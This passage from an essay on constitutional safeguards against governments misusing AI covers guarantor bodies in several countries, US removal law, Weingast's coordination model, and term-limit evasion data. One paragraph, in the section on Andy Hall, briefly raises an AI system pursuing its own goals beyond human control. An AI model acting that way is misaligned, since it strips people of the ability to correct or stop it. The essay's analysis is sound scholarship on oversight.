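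A constitution can also require a legislative supermajority to approve appointments. In South Africa, a committee with members from every party in the National Assembly nominates the Public Protector, and 60 percent of the Assembly must approve the nominee before the president makes the appointment. This favours candidates whom several parties can accept. It also lets a party keep the post empty by refusing to agree, so the constitution needs a way to break the deadlock, such as letting senior judges choose from the shortlist after 60 days.

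### How governments have weakened existing bodies

Mexico's transparency institute, INAI, had seven commissioners with staggered seven-year terms, and had constitutional autonomy from 2014. It could order public bodies to release documents and also protected personal data. In March 2023 President Andrés Manuel López Obrador vetoed two commissioners whom the Senate had chosen. When another commissioner's term ended that month, only four were left. The institute needed five to hold a meeting, so for months it could not decide appeals over failed requests for documents. In August the Supreme Court allowed it to meet with four.

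In November 2024 Congress passed a constitutional amendment to abolish INAI, and the states ratified it. The new governing coalition argued that the change would save money and remove duplication. INAI closed in March 2025, and much of its work went to an anti-corruption ministry that answers to the president. A guaranteed share of revenue, as Ackerman proposed, would have protected INAI's budget but not INAI itself, because the coalition had the votes to amend the constitution. An AI guarantor needs at least as much entrenchment as the rule it protects. Its members also need to be able to stay until their replacements arrive. Otherwise, officials could close it without an amendment by refusing to appoint anyone.

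Hungary's government removed a watchdog, the data-protection commissioner András Jóri, by abolishing his office. Parliament had elected him in 2008 for six years, but the new constitution and a related law replaced his office at the end of 2011 with a new authority under a different head. Jóri lost more than two and a half years of his term, although nobody had shown that he had done anything wrong.

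The EU's Court of Justice ruled in April 2014 that Hungary had broken EU law by ending Jóri's term early. The court reasoned that a supervisor who can lose his post early may start obeying the government to keep it. Reorganising an office therefore threatens its independence as much as dismissing its head does. The ruling came more than two years after Jóri left, and he did not return. A constitution could prevent such removals by letting current members move to any successor body for the rest of their terms. But the drafters of a new constitution could omit that protection, and most countries outside the EU have no comparable court.

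The Greek government left the communications-privacy authority, ADAE, in place but restricted what it could do. The constitution protects ADAE, and until 2021 it could tell people that they had been under surveillance on national security grounds, once doing so no longer endangered the purpose of the surveillance. In 2020 the journalist Thanasis Koukakis asked ADAE whether anyone was monitoring his phone. In March 2021, before he received an answer, Parliament removed ADAE's power to notify people in national security cases. It later emerged that the intelligence service had wiretapped him and that someone had infected his phone with Predator, a commercial spyware program.

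In July 2022 Nikos Androulakis, the leader of an opposition party, revealed that someone had tried to infect his phone with Predator too. ADAE's inquiries at his phone company helped establish that the intelligence service had also wiretapped him. The head of the service and the prime minister's chief aide resigned that August. Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis said the wiretap had been legal but wrong, and the government denied using Predator.

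ADAE kept inspecting phone companies. In January 2023 the Supreme Court's chief prosecutor issued an opinion that ADAE had no power to do so in such cases. ADAE's president, Christos Rammos, nevertheless told the leader of the opposition that the intelligence service had monitored a minister and senior military officers. That September a parliamentary committee replaced several ADAE members shortly before the authority was due to consider a fine against the service. Opposition parties said the vote had fallen short of the three-fifths majority the constitution requires.

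The Council of State, Greece's highest administrative court, ruled in April 2024 that the 2021 ban on notification was unconstitutional. In July, a Supreme Court prosecutor concluded that no state agency had been involved with Predator. ADAE could find official wiretaps because phone companies kept records of them, but Predator works on the phone itself and leaves no such record. An AI guarantor would face the same difficulty with any system that an agency runs outside its official network. The constitution should therefore state the guarantor's powers of inspection and notification in detail, so that a government cannot remove them by statute. It should also let the guarantor inspect contractors, not only ministries.

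### Dismissal in the United States

An American inspector general for AI would be easier to remove than any of these officials. President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general soon after returning to office in January 2025. A federal judge ruled that September that he had broken the law by not giving Congress the required notice, but did not order the officials' reinstatement. According to Wake Up To Politics' *Why We Need a Fourth Branch of Government*, there is also no inspector general for the White House, where a president might keep the most important AI system.

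*Slaughter* lets the president dismiss the heads of executive agencies at will, which limits how far Congress can protect inspectors from dismissal. The Congressional Research Service notes that the ruling leaves open how far Congress may protect inferior officers. An inspector who reported to a cabinet secretary might therefore keep some protection, but the president could still dismiss the secretary.

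The ruling also leaves room for a body that helps Congress with its own work. The Supreme Court contrasted the executive power to sue with powers to investigate and inform, which may simply assist lawmaking. Five justices joined that passage, one fewer than the rest of the opinion. According to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to assist it but may not force them on the president.

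Congress could probably set up an AI inspectorate in the legislative branch, alongside the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending. The inspectorate could keep a register of the executive's AI systems, examine them and publish reports, but it probably could not suspend a system. The Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the law, and stopping an agency's system comes close to telling the agency how to carry out the law. The inspectorate would also need the executive's cooperation or a lawsuit to get access to the systems.

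Congress could also set a quorum for a commission, as the Congressional Research Service suggests. A quorum lets absent members block action, which is useful when people fear what the commission might do but would be harmful in a watchdog. If an AI inspectorate needed five members present to suspend a system, a president could disable it by dismissing three of its seven members, much as vacancies disabled INAI.

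One way to discourage a president from emptying the inspectorate is to have each AI system's registration expire after a year unless the inspectorate renews it. Without inspectors, the president would lose the systems too. But senators could then shut down tax collection that relies on these systems by refusing to confirm new inspectors. Letting a judge renew registrations temporarily would reduce that risk.

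An American guarantor with both protected members and the power to suspend AI systems would almost certainly need a constitutional amendment. In *We Need a Fourth Branch*, Rangappa uses Khaitan's idea to argue for a new branch containing the Justice Department and other institutions that must remain independent. She does not think the difficulty of creating this branch is a reason to stop designing it.

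### Legitimacy and capture

The main democratic objection is that a guarantor's members are unelected and can obstruct elected officials. Under the unitary executive theory, this objection is decisive if the members exercise executive power. It is weaker where the constitution creates the guarantor and defines its task. An inspector who stops a tax agency from choosing audit targets by party is enforcing a rule the country adopted, and can do so without taking a position on tax rates.

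The distinction is less clear in practice. An inspector who suspends a benefits system for being inaccurate, even though the staff it replaced made more mistakes, is in effect making welfare policy. A guarantor responsible for protecting one value will tend to give it too much weight. Its power to suspend should therefore be limited to specific violations, such as political targeting or concealing a system from the register, and ministers and legislators should make general judgements about quality.

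In *Institutions Protecting Democracy*, Tushnet (2018) draws on a South African corruption inquiry to argue that constitutional oversight bodies need some accountability to other political actors as well as independence from them. Publishing reasons for decisions and allowing quick appeals to a court would provide some of this accountability, as would allowing the legislature to remove a member for serious misconduct by a large majority.

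The companies that sell the systems might capture the guarantor even if the president does not. In a separate opinion in *Slaughter*, Justice Neil Gorsuch recalled that William Humphrey, whose dismissal led to the 1935 ruling, joined the Federal Trade Commission with close ties to timber companies that had suffered bad publicity from one of its investigations. An AI inspectorate would be especially exposed to capture because it would compete with AI companies for engineers. The high salaries Ackerman proposes would help. Banning staff from working for a supplier for some years after they leave would help more, though it might put off some of the best candidates.

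Madonsela's successor in South Africa, Busisiwe Mkhwebane, went too far with the remedial power. In 2017 she ordered Parliament to start changing the central bank's constitutional mandate, and a court set the order aside within two months. The National Assembly removed her for misconduct and incompetence in September 2023 by 318 votes to 43, well above the required two-thirds. Courts could correct a bad order fairly quickly, but removing her took until the last weeks of her seven-year term.

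Her case also shows why the president should not be able to suspend a watchdog. The constitution allows this once removal proceedings have begun. In June 2022 President Cyril Ramaphosa suspended Mkhwebane a day after she announced that she had sent him questions about a theft at his farm. The High Court thought the suspension might have been retaliation, but the Constitutional Court upheld it the following year. Ramaphosa may well have had good reasons, since the removal proceedings were already under way, but a court could have made the decision without raising the suspicion that he was protecting himself.

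## Whether a constitutional text can restrain a government

South Africa's Constitutional Court ruled that President Jacob Zuma had to repay part of the cost of the work on his home. He commanded the armed forces and the judges had no soldiers, but he paid. *Parchment and Politics* (Levinson 2011) argues that constitutional lawyers have mostly ignored why powerful people comply with rules that hurt them. The usual answer, that courts enforce the constitution, doesn't explain why a president with an army obeys a judge. Thomas Hobbes doubted that law could bind a sovereign at all, because whoever can repeal a law can free himself from it whenever he likes.

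A self-enforcing constitution is one that those in power obey because breaking it would leave them worse off than following it. No higher police force exists to punish violations, so that task falls to voters, soldiers, officials, lenders and rival politicians. An AI provision will therefore restrain a president only if enough of these people would punish him for breaking it.

### Weingast's model of a ruler and two groups

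Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. A simple version has a ruler and two groups, A and B, and the ruler needs the support of at least one of them to stay in office. It has two steps:

1. The ruler respects everyone's rights, or violates the rights of one group or both.
2. Each group decides whether to resist, without knowing what the other will do. If both resist, the violation fails and the ruler loses office. If only one resists, the violation succeeds.

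The payoffs in this example are illustrative, not Weingast's own. Each group starts with 10. A violation lowers the victim's payoff by 3, and resisting lowers a group's payoff by 1 whether or not it works. Suppose the ruler violates only A's rights, for example by auditing the donors to A's party.

| | B stays out | B resists |
|---|---|---|
| A stays out | A has 7, B has 10 | A has 7, B has 9 |
| A resists | A has 6, B has 10 | A has 9, B has 9 |

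B does better by staying out, whatever A does. A can predict this, and resisting alone would leave A with 6 instead of 7, so A gives in. The ruler gets away with the audit even though the two groups together could have removed him.

If the ruler violated both groups' rights at once, each group's payoff would be 9 if both resisted and 7 if neither did. Each would then be willing to resist if it expected the other to, so a ruler who understands this will target one group at a time.

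B's calculation changes if the game continues, because B may be the next victim and A will have little reason to help a group that did not help it. Suppose B would lose 3 from a later violation against itself and believes that resisting now would prevent it. Giving up 1 to resist is then worthwhile if B puts the chance of that violation above one in three.

The groups must also agree on what counts as a violation. If B thinks the audit is ordinary tax enforcement, it will see no reason to resist. Weingast thinks citizens have difficulty resolving such disagreements without some central arrangement, and a constitution can settle some of them in advance. Madison generally expected little from bills of rights, but in a letter that Levinson quotes, he wrote that rights could be "a signal for rousing & uniting the superior force of the community" against officials who betrayed the public.

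Officials also face a coordination problem. Dragu and Polborn (2013) argue in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* that human rights laws can shape what administrators expect of one another when they receive an order to violate rights. An official who knows that her colleagues also know the order is illegal can expect more of them to refuse, so she is less likely to be alone if she refuses.

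### Promises that a ruler cannot easily take back

A ruler may also want limits on his own power. Before England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown could borrow money and then refuse to repay it, so lenders were wary. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that the revolution made the Crown's promises believable by giving Parliament control over its finances and making the judges independent. The government could then borrow more, at lower interest, because it had less power to cheat its lenders. PolicyEd's *Why Do Some Democracies Survive While Others Fail?* quotes their article's central contrast between rules that a sovereign can readily revise and the same rules when he cannot revise them.

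A modern government might gain from a similar promise about AI. If it wants people to describe their symptoms honestly to a public health chatbot, it would benefit from a believable ban on passing their answers to the police. The argument holds only if the government needs something that people can withhold.

Levinson finds this kind of explanation incomplete because it does not show why members of Parliament would want to protect lenders, or what stopped later politicians from undoing the reforms. For a constitutional commitment to last, he argues, the people who can check a ruler must have reasons to do so, and the arrangement that gives them this power must itself be stable. Social scientists often assume this stability, but the outgoing Federalists' attempt to entrench themselves in the American courts in 1801 did not last. Once Thomas Jefferson's party controlled Congress, it repealed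 the statute they had used and later impeached some of their judges.

Levinson then collects reasons why an institution might last even when it frustrates powerful people. Election losers may accept the result because the alternative is civil war. Parties that expect to alternate in office may both protect independent courts, because each will want them when it is out of power. People also invest in institutions, as when advocacy groups build legal expertise that would lose its value if courts no longer mattered.

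By this reasoning, an AI inspectorate would probably be most vulnerable in its first years. After a decade, opposition legislators, journalists and companies might all rely on its reports and defend it. A governing party that fears losing the next election also has a reason to keep the inspectorate, but a party that expects AI to keep it in office permanently does not.

Josh Chafetz, a law professor, replied to Levinson that self-interest is only part of the explanation, because people also feel morally obliged to obey the community's decisions. The officials who refused to carry out the audits Nixon wanted seem to fit this account well, since they risked their jobs. If Chafetz is right, replacing officials with AI agents removes a moral restraint as well as a practical one. Training the agents to follow the law would be an attempt to restore something similar.

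### When a violation is worth the risk

A simple calculation, again with illustrative numbers, shows how AI could change a president's decision. Suppose a violation is worth 3 to the president, who keeps that benefit whatever happens later but loses 10 if the violation fails. If the chance of failure is *p*, his expected gain is 3 − 10*p*, so he goes ahead only when *p* is below 30 percent.

The donor audit fits these assumptions fairly well, because the letters would frighten donors before the election even if the president later lost office over them. If failure also cancelled the benefit, he would hold back whenever the chance of failure was above about 23 percent (3/13).

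Suppose the audit could fail in any of three ways. Officials have a 20 percent chance of exposing it in time to stop it, the police have a 10 percent chance of refusing to enforce it, and public protest has a 15 percent chance of forcing the president to back down. If these chances are independent, the probability *p* that the audit fails is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.85, or about 39 percent, and the president holds back.

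If obedient AI agents replace most of the officials and the chance of exposure falls to 2 percent, *p* drops to about 25 percent. He then goes ahead, although the constitution is the same and the public thinks no better of the audit. In reality, *p* would probably fall further, because people cannot protest against an audit they don't know about.

Naqvi, Neumärker and Pech (2018) argue in *Consolidated Democracy, Constitutional Stability, and the Rule of Law* that civil servants and police are less willing to carry out unlawful acts if they expect a law-abiding successor government not to enforce those acts. This expectation affects a police officer with 20 years left in her career but not an obedient AI agent.

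Replacing soldiers could lower *p* much further. A president whose soldiers will not fire on a crowd may have to leave office when the crowd refuses to go home.

Taxpayers also restrain a government, because it needs them to work and pay taxes. A state that drew most of its revenue from a few highly automated companies would depend less on the cooperation of millions of people and more on those companies. The companies might use their position to restrain the president or to share in his power.

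AI could change the other numbers as well. If it made the violation worth 5 instead of 3, the president would go ahead at any chance of failure below 50 percent.

It could also help his opponents. Donors who received audit letters could upload them to a shared system, which might show within an hour that nearly all 10,000 letters had gone to supporters of one party. If this raised the chance of successful protest from 15 to 25 percent, *p* would return to about 34 percent and the president would hold back again.

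But detecting a violation does not by itself unite people against it. Each group also needs some confidence that the other has seen the evidence and will act on it. The government could use its own AI to identify organisers early, or to send the two groups different accounts of the same event, as in Rozenshtein's story of the neighbours in Ohio. Making each group doubt that the other would act might be enough, even without convincing B that the audit was fair.

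### Andy Hall's case for political economy

In January 2026 Andy Hall, a political economist at the Hoover Institution who has helped design outside oversight of content moderation at Meta, argued that people who worry about AI and power should use this body of theory. In his essay, excerpted in the Volokh Conspiracy's *AI and Constitutions, from My Hoover Institution Colleague Andy Hall*, he complains that technologists and philosophers have conducted almost the whole debate about AI dictatorship, although political thinkers from Polybius to Madison studied how to constrain rulers and modern economists such as North and Weingast continued that work.

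His main example is a document that the AI company Anthropic calls a constitution for its model, Claude. Anthropic had just published a revised version. Hall considers it thoughtful but denies that it is a constitution, because Anthropic writes it, interprets it, enforces it and can rewrite it at any time. He calls it "enlightened absolutism, written down". The English Crown had the same problem before 1688, when lenders had to trust promises that the Crown could revise. Publishing the document lets outsiders compare Anthropic's conduct with its stated principles, but they would still need some way to penalize a breach.

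Hall separates three dangers that people call AI dictatorship. A company could become too powerful for anyone to regulate, a government could use AI to make political opposition impossible, or an AI system could pursue its own goals with humans unable to stop it. He thinks confusing them makes it nearly impossible to see which safeguards would help.

Weingast's model fits the dictatorial government best, because a president has an office to lose and needs some people's support. A model of a dominant company would need different groups, such as employees, investors, customers and foreign governments. An AI system with its own goals is much harder to fit in, because the calculation above assumes that the ruler loses 10 by failing, and nobody can estimate that loss for a system without knowing what it values. Hall is right that all three are problems of unchecked power, but theories about human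 rulers' incentives may be of rather little use for understanding such an AI system.

### Term limits since 2000

Presidential term limits are a good test of whether a constitutional text restrains a government, because compliance is easy to check. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) covers 234 cases in 106 countries in which a president's final permitted term was due to expire between 2000 and 2018. About a third of the presidents who reached the end of their term tried to stay in power, and outside the strongest democracies about half did.

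| Main strategy | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Get courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor the president can control | 6 | 2 |
| Adopt a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

None of the 60 attempts involved simply ignoring the constitution. An earlier study found nine leaders who had done that, all before 2000. China's government routinely violates the constitutional guarantee of free speech without amending it, yet it amended the constitution in 2018 so that Xi Jinping could serve beyond two terms. Versteeg and colleagues attribute the difference to the precision of term limits. Modern authoritarian leaders usually want to appear to follow the law, and everyone can see when they overstay a term.

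Two-thirds of the attempts succeeded, so the text often changed a president's method without changing the result. Still, presidents usually proposed the change publicly, which gave other people a chance to oppose it. Fifteen of the 40 attempts to amend the constitution failed, mostly because of popular resistance. Protesters in Burkina Faso and Paraguay set fire to their legislatures. In Zambia, President Frederick Chiluba withdrew his support for an amendment the day before its introduction in parliament, when he realised that it might lose. These failures fit Weingast's model, because every group learns what the president intends at the same time when an amendment is proposed.

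Courts did much worse. Only Colombia's court halted an attempt, when it blocked Álvaro Uribe's third term. Niger's court tried and failed. In 30 percent of the successful attempts, courts helped the president stay. This record may slightly understate courts' influence, since some presidents may not have tried because they expected to lose in court. But it is a serious warning for anyone who plans to rely mainly on judges to enforce an AI provision.

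Drafters can make an AI rule as precise as a term limit, but it is harder to make breaches as visible. Everybody knows when a president enters a ninth year in office, but hardly anyone outside a ministry knows whether a reviewer spent 24 minutes on a file or ten seconds. Breaches of a duty to notify people and then wait 14 days are easier to see, because the person who receives a demand can compare its date with the date of the notice.

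### Rights on paper and the organisations that use them

Most authoritarian governments have constitutions; Versteeg and colleagues cite a figure of 93 percent for 1946 to 2008. "Sham Constitutions" (2013), by David Law and Mila Versteeg, documents how often governments ignore the rights their constitutions promise. A sham constitution in this sense guarantees far more than the government delivers, and Kazakhstan's new right over personal data could easily become one of those unkept guarantees.

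Some constitutional rights restrain governments more than others. *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (Chilton and Versteeg, 2016) tested six political rights across countries and divided them into two types. People exercise individual rights, such as free speech, on their own. They exercise organisational rights, such as the rights to form a union or a political party, through a body that has its own reasons and resources to defend them. According to the review *Empirical Constitutional Studies*, the main finding was that organisational rights make a tangible difference to what governments do, while individual rights do not.

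The explanation resembles Weingast's. A union has money, members and a way to mobilize them, so it has solved much of the coordination problem before any violation occurs. Summary, Judgment's *Our Theory on How Rights Matter in a Nutshell* adds that such groups can use a constitutional text even without independent judges, as long as the government wants to appear to follow the rules.

On this evidence, digital rights and neurorights are at a disadvantage, because most of them belong to individuals. The only person known to have won a case under Chile's clause on brain activity is the senator who sponsored it. But organisations can also defend individual rights. The German challenge to police data analysis came from a civil-liberties group working with a journalists' union and a lawyers' association. A drafter could encourage this by letting unions, professional bodies and political parties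 sue over government AI and inspect the records of how it chose its targets.

AI could weaken some of these organisations as well. A strike by tax inspectors would put little pressure on a ministry whose AI agents do the inspecting. A political party or a church would lose less, because its influence does not depend on doing the government's work.

Adding more rights may even do harm. In *The Problem of Constitutional Rights Inflation* (2025), Chilton and Versteeg argue that a longer list of rights gives governments excuses to ignore the ones they dislike. A government could, for instance, point to its new right to digital integrity while it restricts the press. Chilton and Versteeg explore this argument with a survey experiment during a constitutional referendum in Chile, event studies of many countries from 1946 to 2018, and a qualitative case study. Bublitz raised a similar worry about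 neurorights.

### What the data can and cannot establish

Researchers cannot assign constitutions to countries at random. A government that already tolerates unions is more likely to promise a right to form them, so the promise and the tolerance may occur together without one causing the other. Simple comparisons between countries can also understate a provision's effect. A country may ban torture because its police torture people, which makes the ban look useless when that country is compared with countries that never needed one.

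Event studies reduce this problem by comparing the same country before and after a change, which removes constant differences between countries, such as geography or colonial history. But a new constitution often arrives with a new government, so it is hard to tell which one changed police behaviour. Survey experiments can assign people at random, though they measure what respondents say rather than what governments do. Studying many countries at once is still better than generalising from a few famous cases, as *Empirical Constitutional Studies* argues.

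The data on term limits also don't show how often the limits deterred presidents, because they record only attempts to stay in office. A president who left on time may have feared protests, accepted the rule or wanted to retire. Versteeg and colleagues also had to judge what counted as an attempt. They included Chiluba, who took concrete steps, but not Argentina's Cristina Fernández de Kirchner, whose supporters suggested a third term that she never publicly endorsed.

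All of this evidence predates AI-run administration, and the presidents in these cases depended on human officials to run the government and human police to deal with crowds. Protest may have worked better than courts partly because a crowd can sometimes persuade police officers to stand aside. If machines took over much of policing, the historical success rate of protest would be a poor guide to its future success. Presidents' preference for legal methods might change too, since they may keep up an appearance of legality partly because they need the cooperation of people who care about it.

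### Supporting interests, clear lines and structure

Levinson, following Madison, expects a constitutional text to fail when no powerful group wants to uphold it. Madison predicted that if a rebellion alarmed both the people and the government, no written prohibition would stop them from suspending the right to challenge detention in court. A ban on political profiling by AI would be at similar risk after a terrorist attack, when most voters might want the profiling.

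The best reply is that a text can create some of the interests needed to defend it. If a law establishes an inspectorate for government AI, hundreds of people might have careers there within a few years, and lawyers and journalists might come to rely on their findings. Levinson's point about investment supports this. But these interests can grow too slowly to protect the institution. Mexico's transparency institute had staff, a budget and constitutional autonomy for about 11 years before a new majority abolished it.

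Weingast's model suggests a more hopeful view, that a constitutional text helps by giving a government's opponents a clear limit to defend. The evidence on term limits partly supports this. Members of hostile parties may never agree on whether an AI system is fair, but they can agree that an agency sent its demands on the second day instead of the fourteenth. Greece's proposed Article 5B would not give them a rule that definite.

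However, a determined ruler can often evade a clear rule, as 40 presidents did. A clear rule can also make conduct that stops just short of breaking it look acceptable. An agency that waits the full 14 days and then audits only opposition donors can truthfully say it kept to the timetable. A precise procedure therefore needs a broader ban on political targeting alongside it, even though violations of that ban are harder to prove.

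Others would rely more on the structure of government than on guarantees of rights. Madison hoped to protect rights indirectly, by giving power to people who had their own reasons to defend those rights. For AI, this approach would focus less on listing forbidden uses and more on who can inspect the executive's systems, who pays for them and who can switch them off.

Levinson points out that Madison never explained why a rule about structure would be harder to ignore than a right. One possible reason is that many groups want to keep a legislature, because a group that loses one vote may win the next, while a particular right may have few defenders when the government violates it. But Levinson also finds that ambition has not kept the American branches in balance as Madison expected, because politicians gain more from achieving their policies than from defending their branch.

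Chilton and Versteeg's findings weaken the contrast between structure and rights. The right to form a political party has a structural effect because it creates a permanent rival to the government. In the donor audit, the opposition party has the money, lawyers and motive to fight for all its donors at once. If the constitution also gave the opposition access to the agency's record of how the system chose its targets, the opposition could show the governing party's donors what a future president could do to them.
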